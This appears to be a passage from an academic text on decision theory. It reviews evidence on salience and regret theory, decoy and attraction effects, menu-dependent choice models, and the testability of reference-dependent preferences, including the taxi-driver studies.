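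Her choice from all three options is still well defined. For larger menus, Bordalo and colleagues suggest comparing each payoff with the other options' average payoff in the same state. Under this rule the long shot is worth 12.18 to her, the sure sum 7 and the likelier gamble 6.77, so she takes the long shot. Without the sure sum on the menu, she would have chosen the likelier gamble instead, so her choices violate IIA.

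The theory allows some cycles, but Bordalo and colleagues prove that none can occur among independent lotteries that share the same two or three possible payoffs, because the ranking of the states is then the same in every comparison. A cycle among such lotteries would be evidence against the theory.

### Giving up transitivity

The economist Giacomo Lanzani has worked out which assumption of expected utility theory has to go if correlation is to matter. Lanzani (2023), in *Correlation Made Simple*, shows that it is transitivity, the assumption that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. In this framework, a preference applies to a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every pair of payoffs from two options. Keeping the other assumptions, the person takes the first option if

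sum over all pairs of p(x, y) × φ(x, y) > 0

where φ(x, y) is the advantage of getting x when the alternative would have paid y, and φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). If φ(x, y) is simply u(x) − u(y), the sum is the difference between two expected utilities and correlation drops out. With any other φ, correlation can matter.

Salience theory fits this scheme if a state's weight depends directly on σ. Then φ(x, y) is that weight times v(x) − v(y). The rank-based version does not quite fit, because a state's weight also depends on which other states there are. Bordalo and colleagues use ranks for convenience and report that their main results also hold with smooth weights.

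Regret theory, proposed by Bell (1982) and by Loomes and Sugden (1982), also fits the scheme. A person anticipates how she will feel if the option she turned down does better, and large regrets count more than proportionately. She would also prefer the first die lottery to the second, because missing out on 5 dollars once is worse than missing out on 1 dollar five times. Herweg and Müller (2020) find that, for choices between two options, the original regret theory is a special case of salience theory, which is in turn a special case of a more general regret theory from 1987.

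Such choices may therefore not reveal whether someone is drawn to a contrast between payoffs or afraid of regret. Showing people an additional lottery that they cannot choose could help distinguish the two, because it could change what stands out, but nobody can regret turning down something that was never available. Cary Frydman and Milica Mormann found that adding such a lottery changed how people valued the others, which favours the attention explanation.

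### Sorting people into types

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) ran a stricter test than the online survey, paying 283 people in Lausanne, mostly students, according to their choices. Each person faced several versions of the Allais problems twice, once with independent payoffs and once with correlated ones. Prospect theory predicts that correlation won't change how often people switch in Allais's direction, whereas salience theory predicts that they will stop switching when payoffs are correlated.

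Neither prediction was right. People showed the Allais pattern in 28.3% of possible cases when payoffs were independent and in 16.9% when they were correlated. The opposite pattern was much rarer and equally common in both conditions, so Bruhin and colleagues treat it as error. Once they subtract it, the Allais pattern is about twice as common with independent payoffs as with correlated ones.

The pattern that remains under correlation is a problem for both Lanzani's formula and salience theory. When both options pay the same amount in a state, φ is zero, so changing that shared amount should not affect anyone's choice. Chew and Zhang conclude that a model of this kind does not fit behaviour in the correlated Allais problem, and propose replacing independence with a weaker assumption.

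Bruhin and colleagues suspected that different people follow different theories. They fitted a statistical model with three types of people, one for each theory, and assigned each person to the type that best matched their choices. Prospect theory best described 38% of people, salience theory 34% and expected utility theory 28%, and almost everyone fell clearly into one of the three groups.

The average δ in the salience group was 0.924, which is low enough to explain the Allais paradox because this group's utility from money was strongly curved. With linear utility, it would be too close to 1. The curvature makes an extra 100 dollars on top of 2,400 worth so little that a person takes the sure sum in the first choice whatever her δ. Salience therefore only has to shift the second choice towards the riskier lottery, which a δ of 0.924 does.

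The researchers then used the types to predict preference reversals. The same people had also chosen between six other pairs of bets and later priced each bet separately. Net of reversals in the unexpected direction, the salience group reversed its preferences in 43% of cases, compared with 33% for the expected utility group and 26% for the prospect theory group. The fitted model predicted the differences between the groups almost exactly. This is one of the better results for any model of context effects, because the model predicted a kind of behaviour that the researchers had not used to fit it.

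But all three groups reversed their preferences about 27 percentage points more often than predicted, including the group described by a theory in which reversals happen only by mistake. The predictions also explained only 5% of the variation between people. Estimating separate parameters for each person made the predictions worse, apparently because those estimates mostly reflected noise. So the model describes a stable difference between groups better than a stable preference in any one person.

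### Correlation or the number of columns

Experimenters usually show lotteries in a table with one column for each state. In the second Allais problem, the table has three columns when payoffs are correlated and four when they are independent. The riskier lottery's 2,500 and the safer lottery's zero each appear once in the three-column table and twice in the four-column table. Someone who gives more weight to payoffs she sees more often will therefore find the riskier lottery more attractive in the four-column table, whether or not she cares about correlation. In 1993, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden showed that this event-splitting effect had inflated earlier evidence for regret theory. After they controlled for it, the remaining effect of correlation was not statistically significant.

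Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting*, applied the same control to salience theory. They gave three Allais problems to 296 students in Beijing. Half saw the usual tables with three or four columns, and the other half always saw five columns, arranged so that correlation changed while each lottery's row kept the same payoffs with the same probabilities. The table below shows the percentage-point increase in the Allais pattern when payoffs went from correlated to independent, after subtracting switches in the opposite direction.

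| | Usual tables | Five columns throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities (33%, 66%, 1%) | 46 | 11 |
| Second problem | 24 | −1 |
| Third problem | 28 | −14 |
| All three combined | 33 | −1 |

The results looked like strong support for salience theory with the usual tables, but the average effect disappeared when the number of columns was held constant. About a quarter of the effect remained in the original problem, where it was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the third problem showed a significant effect opposite to the theory's prediction. Loewenfeld and Zheng had planned to analyse only the three problems together, which is another reason to give the 11 points little weight.

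In salience theory, splitting a state into two with the same payoffs changes nothing, because only their total probability matters. A defender could object that five columns are hard to take in and may hide contrasts that would otherwise attract attention. The defender may be right, but the theory does not include such an effect.

Anticipating this problem, Bruhin and colleagues showed half their subjects the independent lotteries side by side, without a table of states. They reasoned that splitting should matter more in the table, where repeated payoffs are more prominent, but the effect of correlation appeared in both formats. Loewenfeld and Zheng point out that the problem remains in the side-by-side format, because it shows each payoff once when the lotteries are independent, while the correlated lotteries still appear in a table that repeats the riskier lottery's zero and the safer lottery's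 2,400. That repetition makes the safer lottery look better under correlation, which is also what salience theory predicts. The classification into types may therefore partly reflect how people respond to tables, although this alone would not explain why the salience group later reversed its preferences more often.

The evidence from a second kind of choice is no clearer. Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and Mats Köster used pairs of lotteries with the same mean and variance, such as these:

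- a 64% chance of 135 and a 36% chance of 60
- a 64% chance of 81 and a 36% chance of 156

If the two lotteries pay off in opposite circumstances, the most salient state has payoffs of 60 and 156, which favours the lottery with the prize of 156. If they tend to pay off together, the most salient state has payoffs of 135 and 81, which favours the other lottery. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster found the predicted shift in 2020. Loewenfeld and Zheng repeated the experiment with similar tables and found the opposite shift. The share choosing lotteries like the one with the 156 prize fell from 56% to 42% when the payoffs became negatively correlated. With the number of columns held constant, the share fell only from 53% to 51%. Two other teams reproduced the original finding in their own versions of the experiment, but no team found the predicted effect of correlation after controlling for the number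 of columns.

Correlation may still matter to some people. In *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), Loewenfeld and Zheng report that choices on the whole responded to correlation, but in the opposite direction to what salience and regret theory predict, and that a minority of people produced this result. In the die example, they would choose the second lottery, which pays slightly more on five of the six faces. In *Correlation sensitivity* (2024), Loewenfeld and Zheng set out to test two explanations. One is that a large difference in payoffs counts for less, relative to its size, than a small one. The other is that people simply prefer whichever option is more likely to pay more.

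Event-splitting is much better established than the effects of correlation. Guhling (2026) describes it as well documented, though there is little evidence on whether splitting an event into more parts strengthens the effect. In c(A, f), f therefore has to include the layout. In the Beijing experiment, changing the table shifted the frequency of the Allais pattern by 34 points more than correlation alone did.

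### The same bet in different numbers

*Testing for salience effects in choices under risk* (Nielsen, Sebald and Sørensen, 2021) avoids the problem by testing diminishing sensitivity instead of correlation. Its 473 participants in Denmark received some money and could bet up to 100 kroner of it. In one condition, each krone bet returned 1.10 with a 60% chance and 0.10 otherwise, and each krone not bet returned 0.40. In another, all three returns were 0.50 higher, but participants started with 50 kroner less. The two changes cancel out, so someone who bets y kroner ends up with either 100 + 0.7y or 100 − 0.3y in both conditions.

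The ratios between the returns differ, however. In the first condition, the safe return is four times the bad return on the bet, while the good return is 2.75 times the safe one, so the bad outcome is more salient. With the higher returns, these ratios are 1.5 and 1.78, so the good outcome is more salient and people should bet more.

Everyone made the choice in four conditions, in varying order. As the returns rose, the average bet went from 67.5 kroner to 71.7, then 77.3, then 76.5. Nielsen and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in the contrast in favour of the good outcome has the same effect as a 0.39% increase in its odds. Expected utility theory, regret theory and Kőszegi and Rabin's model predict no change, since the final amounts are the same in every condition. Splitting cannot explain the increase either, because every condition had the same two outcomes with the same probabilities.

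The results count against the rank-based version of the theory. Under that version, the average bet should jump once, when the good outcome overtakes the bad one, and otherwise stay the same. Instead, it rose significantly from the first condition to the second and again from the second to the third, which smooth weights fit better.

A rival explanation is that people evaluated only the money they could bet and ignored the rest. With diminishing sensitivity to gains, as in prospect theory, they would take more risk as all the returns rose. Nielsen and colleagues calculate that, for this explanation to work with the usual amount of curvature, people would have to treat the 60% chance of winning as if it were 30 to 40%, while earlier estimates of probability weighting imply 50 to 60%. This makes the explanation unlikely in its standard form, but a different account of how people separate the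 bet from the rest of their money might still work.

The experiment supports the idea that people respond to proportional contrasts. It cannot support the prediction about correlation, though, because one of the two investments was safe and so their payoffs could be paired in only one way. The experiment also shows that final amounts and probabilities are not enough to predict what someone will bet. The function's inputs must be the returns as people saw them, even when other numbers describe the same bet.

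## Modelling choices that depend on the menu

In salience theory, adding a third lottery can change which of two others a person picks, because it changes which payoffs stand out. Menus can also affect choices that involve no uncertainty. A guest may leave an apple in the bowl because it is the last one. A shopper may like a mug more when a worse one is next to it, or buy it because she overlooked a better one. All of these people can violate IIA in the same way, but each must be modelled with a different function c(A, f), and an observer could recover a ranking from only some of these functions.

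### Two conditions for a single ranking

Economists use two conditions, which Amartya Sen named alpha and beta, to test whether one ranking fits a person's choices. The conditions allow for ties, so C(A) denotes the set of options on menu A that she would be content to take.

- Alpha: if x is in C(B), and a smaller menu A taken from B still contains x, then x is in C(A).
- Beta: if x and y are both in C(A), and B is a larger menu that includes all of A, then C(B) contains both or neither.

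In sporting terms, alpha means that a world champion from Pakistan must also be a champion of Pakistan. Beta means that if one of two joint champions of Pakistan is a world champion, so is the other. If a person always chooses just one option from each menu, beta adds no restriction and alpha is the same as IIA. In general, a person's choices satisfy both conditions on every menu exactly when they fit a single ranking, possibly with ties.

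Three options are enough to violate alpha:

C({x, y}) = {x}
C({x, y, z}) = {y}

She picks y from all three, but no longer wants it once z has gone.

A violation of beta can look milder. Suppose a shopper would happily take either of two mugs, A and B. The shop then adds D, an inferior version of B, and now she would take only B. Alpha still holds, but no ranking in which A and B tie can produce these choices.

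### Manners and information

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are inconsistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. For example, a polite guest takes nothing when the bowl holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. In a 1997 paper, Sen adds that it can matter who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she will not rush to it herself.

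A simple model of such a guest has a fixed ranking and a set N(A) of the options that manners allow on menu A. She picks the highest-ranked option in N(A). She always ranks taking an apple above taking nothing, and adding a second apple to the menu changes only what manners allow her to take.

A menu can also carry information. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when the restaurant offers chicken or steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, which suggest a skilled cook. Suppose steak is worth 10 to her from a good cook and 2 from a bad one, while chicken is worth 6 either way. If she thinks the cook has a 40% chance of being good, steak is worth 5.2 on average and she orders chicken. If the frog's legs raise that chance to 80%, steak is worth 8.4 on average and she orders it. In both cases she maximizes the expected value of u(x) given the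 menu A, with the same u.

These explanations imply different behaviour outside the original menus. Frog's legs on the menu should stop affecting the customer's choice once a friend tells her how good the cook is. The guest already knows everything about the apples, but she should accept the last one if the host puts it on her plate.

### Comparing options attribute by attribute

Neither manners nor information explains why a worse mug would make B more attractive. In 1993, Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson proposed that people compare each option with the others on the menu, one attribute at a time. In a simplified version of their model, the value of x on menu A is

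V(x, A) = v(x) + θ × the sum over the other options y of R(x, y)

where v(x) is its value in isolation and R(x, y) is the advantages of x over y divided by its advantages plus its disadvantages. As with loss aversion, disadvantages weigh more than equal advantages.

Suppose mug A is worth 4 for its looks and 1 for its capacity, and mug B is worth 1 for its looks and 4 for its capacity, so both are worth 5 in total. Mug D is worth 1 for its looks and 3 for its capacity. B dominates D because it looks as good and holds more. A does not dominate D, because A holds less. Let disadvantages count double and θ be 0.7. Against each other, A and B both get 3/(3 + 6), or one third, so they tie. Against D, B has no disadvantages and gets 1, while A gets 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43. Adding D therefore raises the value of B by 0.7 and that of A by only 0.3, which puts B ahead by 0.4.

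This is the attraction effect, with D as the decoy. If large disadvantages also count more than proportionately, the model produces the compromise effect, in which people favour a middle option because it has no large disadvantage against either extreme.

In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), a decoy can reverse which of two options people choose more often just by changing how those options rank on each attribute, even if people consider the same attributes as before.

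### Overlooking options

A person may also rank all the options consistently but fail to notice some of them. Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay published a model of this in 2012, in which she notices only a part Γ(A) of the menu A and picks the option she ranks highest in that part. With no limits on Γ, the model would fit any behaviour, because she might have noticed only the option she picked. They therefore assume that removing an option she had not noticed doesn't change which options she notices.

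This assumption lets an observer infer some of her preferences. If she picks x from a menu but would pick something else if y were removed, she must have noticed y. Since she picked x anyway, she prefers x to y.

Now suppose she picks A from {A, B} and B from {A, B, D}. Removing D changes her choice, so she noticed D and prefers B to it. Her choices don't show whether she prefers A or B. She may prefer A but have been distracted from it by D, or she may prefer B but have overlooked it until D drew her attention to that kind of mug. A shop assistant could find out by pointing out all the mugs and seeing which one she picks.

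Choices among only three options can't refute this model, because every preference they reveal is for the option she picks from the full menu. With four options, her choices can contradict it. Suppose she picks x from {x, y, z} but z from {x, z}. The model then implies that she prefers x to y. If she also picks y from {w, x, y} but w from {w, y}, the model implies that she prefers y to x, which contradicts the first preference.

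Another possibility is that she has no preference between A and B. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, model people who rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. In the simplest version, a person asked to rank a menu picks at random among the complete rankings that are consistent with the preferences she does have. Suppose her only firm preference is for B over D. Asked to rank A and B, she puts each first half the time. When D is added to the menu, three rankings are consistent with her preference: B-D-A, B-A-D and A-B-D. B comes first in two of them, so she now puts B first two thirds of the time, even though her incomplete preferences have not changed.

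### Redescribing the options

Defenders of a single ranking reply to examples like Sen's that "the last apple" and "an apple that leaves one for someone else" are different options. If the guest ranks taking nothing below an apple that leaves one for someone else but above the last apple, her choices satisfy alpha again. The same reply works for the mug owner, who can rank "keeping my mug" above 5 dollars and "getting a mug" below it.

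Redescribing options to include their menu can make any choice function fit a ranking, which is a problem for this approach. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) shows this by replacing each option x with the pair "x, chosen from menu K". Each new option appears on only one menu, so no two choices can conflict.

John Broome raised this problem about transitivity in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the trip to stay at home seems cowardly. Maurice can escape the cycle by treating staying at home when the alternative is Rome as a different option from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. But if he may always draw such distinctions, transitivity does not rule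 out any pattern of preferences.

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice must therefore show that avoiding cowardice is a good reason to care about the difference. Under this rule, the polite guest's choices seem consistent but the shopper's do not, since a worse mug on the shelf gives her no reason to value B more.

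Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* also criticizes attempts to save rationality requirements by describing outcomes more finely. Hadrien Mamou's *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* resists Broome's conclusion that rationality must restrict what people may prefer. In Mamou's view, standard decision theory assumes that the description of the problem already captures everything relevant to the person. This answer may protect the theory, but someone still has to decide what the description should include.

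Broome's limit is also too strict in one way for describing behaviour. The shopper may react to D as consistently as the guest reacts to the last apple, even if only the guest has a good reason.

### Listing the properties that may count

In Dietrich and List's model, an analyst first lists the properties that could matter to a choice. Some belong to the option alone, such as being a big fruit. Others belong to the context alone, such as the basket containing something covered in chocolate. A third kind depends on both, such as not being the last fruit of its kind. The analyst then describes a person by the properties she cares about in each context and one fixed ranking of bundles of properties.

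The fictional Polite Pauline always cares about size and politeness, and ranks any polite choice above any impolite one. From two small apples and one big banana, she takes a small apple. Weak-willed William has the same ranking, but the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners. If the basket also contains a small chocolate-covered pear, he takes the banana.

If William cares about different things in two contexts, the contexts must differ in some property on the analyst's list, so the list determines what the model can explain. If it includes "being this option on this menu", the model can fit any choice, just as unlimited redescription can. With the short list for the fruit basket, two small plums and a big banana offer the same bundles as two small apples and a big banana, so the model predicts that Pauline will take a plum, even if nobody has ever seen her offered one. If she takes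 the banana, either the model is wrong or the list is missing a relevant property.

The list sometimes allows more than one explanation, and Dietrich and List give two for the attraction effect. The shopper may always care about how many of the other options each mug beats outright. Or she may care about different comparisons on different menus, because each mug on display prompts her to compare the others with it. Both explanations fit the same choices, but only in the first does her concern stay the same across menus. To decide between such explanations, Dietrich and List suggest using evidence besides choices, such as what people report, and otherwise favouring explanations that use few properties and change them little between contexts.

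### A base value plus the effects of other options

Statistical models of choice make the effects of a menu into numbers that an analyst can estimate. The utility of option j on menu S is

uⱼ(S) = vⱼ + the sum over other options k of vⱼ(k) + the sum over pairs k, l of vⱼ(k, l) + …

where vⱼ is its base value, vⱼ(k) is the effect of having k on the menu, and vⱼ(k, l) is any further effect of having both k and l. The chance that someone picks j is proportional to e raised to the power uⱼ(S). If all the menu terms are zero, this is the ordinary logit model, in which the odds between two options never depend on the others.

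Suppose A and B have equal utility, so each gets 50% of choices, and a decoy adds 0.4 to the utility of B. The odds of B against A become e^0.4, or 1.49 to 1, so B's share rises to 1.49/2.49, or about 60%.

That figure leaves out anyone who buys the decoy. B's share of all customers rises above 50% only if fewer than about 16.5% of them choose D. This matters because, when people have fixed rankings, adding an option can change the odds between A and B but can never raise B's overall share. Anyone who picks B from the larger menu ranks it first there, so she would also have picked it from the smaller one. The condition that adding an option never raises an existing option's share is called regularity, and a strong attraction effect violates it.

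With all its terms, the formula can reproduce any set of choice shares, so no observed shares could contradict it. With 20 products, it also has over half a million terms per product, far too many to estimate. Analysts therefore often keep only the base values and the effects of single options, which leaves 400 terms and yields a testable prediction. If one decoy adds 0.4 to B's value relative to A's and another adds 0.3, the two together should add 0.7 and bring B's share against A to 67%. The compromise effect also requires terms for pairs of options, because an option becomes a compromise only when the menu includes an extreme on each side of it.

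Even unlimited data would not identify every term in the model, because choices depend only on differences in utility. In the Tversky and Simonson example, the decoy D raised B's utility by 0.7 and A's by 0.3. An observer could learn only that B gained 0.4 relative to A, not whether D had made B better or A worse.

### A neural version

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate these effects from the options' features, such as price and travel time, so it can also score options that were not in its training data. The network turns each option's features into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the menu, and uses the average to adjust each option's list. One round of adjustment covers the effects of single options, a second adds the effects of pairs, and so on. An analyst can therefore choose how complicated the effects may be by setting the number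 of rounds.

An ordinary logit model, applied to records of how people in the San Francisco area travelled to the shops, gave the option people chose a typical probability of 17.8%. Adding the effects of single options raised this to 20.8%, and DeepHalo reached 21.7%. When Zhang and colleagues limited DeepHalo to the effects of single options and pairs, it fitted these data almost as well as the full version. A few simple terms therefore seem to account for most of the improvement, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to write the function down.

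A menu-dependent model can predict choices better even if no individual's preferences depend on the menu. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method, DeepHalo, with invented market shares for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up each have 50% of the market when they are the only options, but when Pepsi is added, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%. DeepHalo represents this as Pepsi lowering the utility of Coke relative to 7-Up. But the same shares would arise if everyone's preferences were fixed, with half the people preferring 7-Up to both colas and the other half preferring both colas to 7-Up. If 98% of the cola drinkers like Pepsi better than Coke, they buy Coke only when Pepsi is unavailable, and Coke's share falls to 1% when Pepsi is added.

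Differences in taste may explain much of the improvement in real data too. Zhang and colleagues also tested RUMnet, a neural model that allows for differences in taste but not for menu effects. It achieved about four fifths of DeepHalo's improvement over the ordinary logit model on a survey of travel in London, and about half on hotel bookings from Expedia. The rest of the improvement could come from real menu effects or just from a better-designed network. Nobody assigned these menus at random, and travellers with a car among their options probably differ in other ways from those without one.

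### Whether decoys work

Experimenters can avoid these problems by showing different menus to randomly chosen groups. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto did so in 1982 and found that adding a dominated option could raise the share of people choosing the option that dominated it, which violates regularity. Dozens of studies reported the same effect, and marketing courses and popular books began to cover it.

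Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, noticed that nearly all of these studies described products with a small table of numbers, so they ran 38 studies of their own. When numbers described every attribute, they found a significant attraction effect in four cases out of five. When they added pictures or words to the numbers, they found one in two cases out of five. In the other 27 studies, people could judge at least one attribute without a number, for example by seeing or tasting it, and none of these studies showed a significant attraction effect.

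Some studies changed only the format. The table shows the share of people choosing the target, the option the decoy was meant to help, without and then with the decoy. The picture for a gamble was a wheel with the chance of winning shaded, and for a television it was a photograph showing the picture quality.

| Target | Numbers only | With a picture |
|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
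| 28% chance of $33 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Television for $350 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

In the statistical model, the decoy in the second row added about 0.8 to the target's relative utility when people read the odds as a number, twice as much as in the mug example. It added 0.03 when they saw the odds on a wheel.

One of the mechanisms that Simonson and Tversky proposed would explain why it matters whether options are described with numbers. Suppose three cars do 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first and second cars but $7,000 between the second and third, so the second looks like a bargain. People couldn't calculate this from photographs of the cars.

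Some of the numerical results are less solid than others. Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study with 4,033 people on the web, and the target's share in the numerical version went from 29% to 28% when the decoy was added. They still report an attraction effect, because they assume that the 16% who chose the decoy answered at random and that as many random answers went to each of the other televisions. With those answers removed, the target's share rises from 10% to 23%. Without that assumption, its share among people who chose either the target or its competitor rose only from 29% to 33%.

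Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, across 23 kinds of product, and got a reliable effect only 11 times (*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*).

Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that these failures are no surprise, because a decoy should do little when people already care strongly about something else or are unlikely to notice that one option dominates another. Huber and his co-authors also objected that a decoy must not be repulsive. This is a fair criticism of the studies that used a mouldy orange to promote an orange and half-strength grape Kool-Aid to promote the normal kind. The diluted drink cut the share of normal grape from 53% to 39%, which looks more like disgust spreading to the normal drink than a failed comparison.

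The criticism does not apply to the gambles. A slightly smaller prize is not disgusting. In the two gamble studies in the table, at most 1% of the people who saw wheels chose the decoy, so they apparently noticed that it was worse, but the decoy did not make the target more attractive.

Later findings are mixed. In 2021, Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett reported an attraction effect of zero in naturalistic choices. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects in leading marketing journals and concluded that the attraction and compromise effects have the best support in realistic settings. However, most of the tests did not make people pay for what they chose, and journals may be less likely to publish tests that find no effect.

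According to the studies that Lang collects, realism does not always weaken the attraction effect. Marcel Lichters and colleagues found in 2017 that the effect was larger when people spent real money, while other studies found that real payment makes the compromise effect smaller. Letting people sample the product weakened the attraction effect in a 2024 study by Fridman and colleagues. In a 2025 study, Hasan and colleagues found the attraction effect weaker with graphs than with numbers, and strongest when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor third.

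A single estimate of D's effect on B would therefore be wrong in most of these settings. The effect of a decoy depends on how the shop displays the mugs, whether customers can handle them and whether they are really paying, so a model fitted to choices from tables of numbers may predict choices from a shelf poorly.

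## Judging whether the fitted function is testable and stable

An analyst can always add inputs to c(A, f), such as how a shop displays its mugs or whether customers spend real money. Each new input makes past choices easier to fit. A close fit is therefore good evidence for a stable function only if some possible choices would have contradicted the model, the model also predicts choices in new contexts, and repeated measurements give the same parameters.

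### Why free reference points fit any choices

Freeman shows that analysts can fit any choices a person makes if they may set her reference points and utility function after seeing those choices. Let v(y | x) be the value of y to someone whose reference point is x. Set v(x | x) to 1 for every option x, and v(y | x) to 0 whenever y differs from x, so that she always prefers her reference point. Then assume that her reference point on each menu was the option she chose. If she takes the mug over 5 dollars on Monday and the 5 dollars over the mug on Tuesday, her reference point was the mug on Monday and the money on Tuesday. Because analysts can set a separate reference point for each choice, no choice she makes can contradict the model.

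A more realistic utility function can still be consistent with any choices. *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Blow and Crawford, 2026) proves this for someone buying goods at market prices. The proof sets her reference point at whatever she bought, then values each gain of a good at its lowest price in the data and each loss at its highest. Suppose wine has cost between 4 and 6 dollars and bread between 1 and 2. On a day when wine costs 5 and bread costs 1, she could swap a bottle for five loaves. But losing the bottle counts for 6 and gaining the loaves for only 5, so she keeps what she has. She likewise has no reason to switch to any other bundle she could afford, on any day in the data. Any purchases she made would therefore fit a utility function in which she likes more of everything and is loss-averse in an ordinary way.

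An analyst must therefore be able to predict the reference point without looking at the choice it is meant to explain, for instance by asking people what they expect or by averaging their past outcomes. Blow and Crawford show that even this is not enough to test the model unless sensitivity is constant, meaning that a person's ranking of bundles may depend on which goods are gains and which are losses, but not on how far away the reference point is. The linear function behind the mug prices of 3.33 and 7.50 has this property, but prospect theory's value function does not, because its sensitivity diminishes. Without constant sensitivity, only inconsistent choices at exactly the same reference point can contradict the model, and ordinary utility theory rules those out too.

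These results assume that the analyst has not committed to a specific formula. Committing to one, such as a power function with an exponent of 0.88, rules out a lot of behaviour, but any test of the model then also tests the formula, as Tversky and Kahneman warned.

### What personal equilibrium rules out

Personal equilibrium constrains the reference point by requiring people to predict their own choices correctly. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, worked out what this implies for choices from known menus without uncertainty. Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, restates their result and sketches the proof. The notation x R y means that someone who expects to take x would not switch to y. A person's choices are personal equilibria for some utility function exactly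 when there is a relation R, covering every pair of options, such that she is willing to take x from a menu if and only if x R y for every other option y on it. Adding Kőszegi and Rabin's formula does not restrict her choices further, because the analyst may decide which features of the options count as separate goods.

The relation R need not be transitive, and this is the only way such choices can depart from a single ranking. When the mug owner in the running example knows she will choose between a mug and a sum of money, either choice is a personal equilibrium if the sum is between 3.33 and 7.50 dollars. The mug therefore ties with both 4 dollars and 7 dollars, although 7 dollars beats 4. From a menu of all three, she might take the mug or the 7 dollars but never the 4. In Sen's terms, her choices satisfy alpha and violate beta. A violation of alpha would refute the model, but to establish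 one, an observer would have to watch her choose from the smaller menu many times and see that she never takes an option she took from the larger one.

Under the choice-acclimating version, the chooser takes the option with the highest v(x | x), so her choices from menus always fit a single ranking. This version's distinctive predictions, such as her turning down a free chance of winning, come entirely from the formula for utility.

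Preferred personal equilibrium allows more departures from a ranking but still has testable limits. Freeman proves that three axioms describe it completely. For someone who always picks a single option, they amount to the following:

- Expansion: if she picks x from each of two menus, she also picks x when the two are combined.
- Weak WARP (a weaker form of the weak axiom of revealed preference): if she picks x over y when nothing else is available, and also picks x from some large menu that includes y, then she never picks y from a menu in between.
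- Restricted Transitivity: if she picks x over y as a pair but y from some larger menu containing both, she must prefer expecting x to expecting y. Preferences that she reveals in this way must be transitive.

One of Freeman's examples shows what the axioms permit. A person with linear utility, η = 1 and λ = 3 can choose 1,000 dollars for sure or a 50% chance of 2,900. A third option has a 50% chance of paying nothing, a 25% chance of paying 2,000 and a 25% chance of paying 4,100. The table gives the value of each option under each expectation.

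| What she expects | Sure 1,000 | Even chance of 2,900 | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Even chance of 2,900 | −1,350 | 0 | −75 |
| Third option | −1,575 | −450 | −262.50 |

With only the first two options available, she would carry out a plan to take either one, and she prefers the plan to take the sure 1,000. When the third option is added, she would abandon that plan, because the third option is worth 1,050 to someone who expects 1,000. Of the two remaining plans, she prefers the even chance of 2,900. Adding an option that she doesn't take therefore switches her choice from the sure sum to the gamble. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the third option would have tempted her away from the sure sum, and so learns something about v.

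The attraction effect looks similar to the gambler's case but violates the Expansion axiom. Under preferred personal equilibrium, a shopper who picks mug A over B, and A over the decoy D, must pick A from all three. If adding the decoy leads her to pick B, her choices refute the model. The gambler's choices satisfy Expansion because she would take the third option over the sure 1,000 if those were the only two. The model is therefore testable, but wherever the attraction effect is real, the model is wrong as a general account of how menus affect choice.

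### Taxi drivers and their targets

New York taxi drivers have become a standard test case because many of them choose their own hours. In 1997, Colin Camerer and colleagues found that drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour, and suggested that drivers stop work when they reach a daily earnings target. Henry Farber later treated these targets as hidden variables and estimated them from newer data. The estimates were unstable, which made Farber doubt that the idea of a target was useful. Blow and Crawford suggest that unstable estimates should be expected when the reference point is free.

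Blow and Crawford reanalysed Farber's records of 584 shifts by 21 drivers. They first tested ordinary utility theory, which a driver contradicts if, on each of two days, he chose that day's combination of hours and earnings when he could have had the other day's. Only 7 of the 21 drivers never did this, and most of those 7 had few recorded shifts. Blow and Crawford then added targets for hours and earnings, set at either the average of the driver's other shifts or his previous shift. With these targets, they could account for almost all of most drivers' choices.

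However, a model with targets is more flexible than one without, so it has to fit at least as well. Blow and Crawford corrected for this with a measure based on work by Reinhard Selten. They scored how close a driver's choices came to fitting the model, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the probability that random choices would fit it exactly. A model that scores 0.95 for closeness gets only 0.05 if 90% of random choices would fit it exactly, while one that scores 0.70 gets 0.60 if 10% would.

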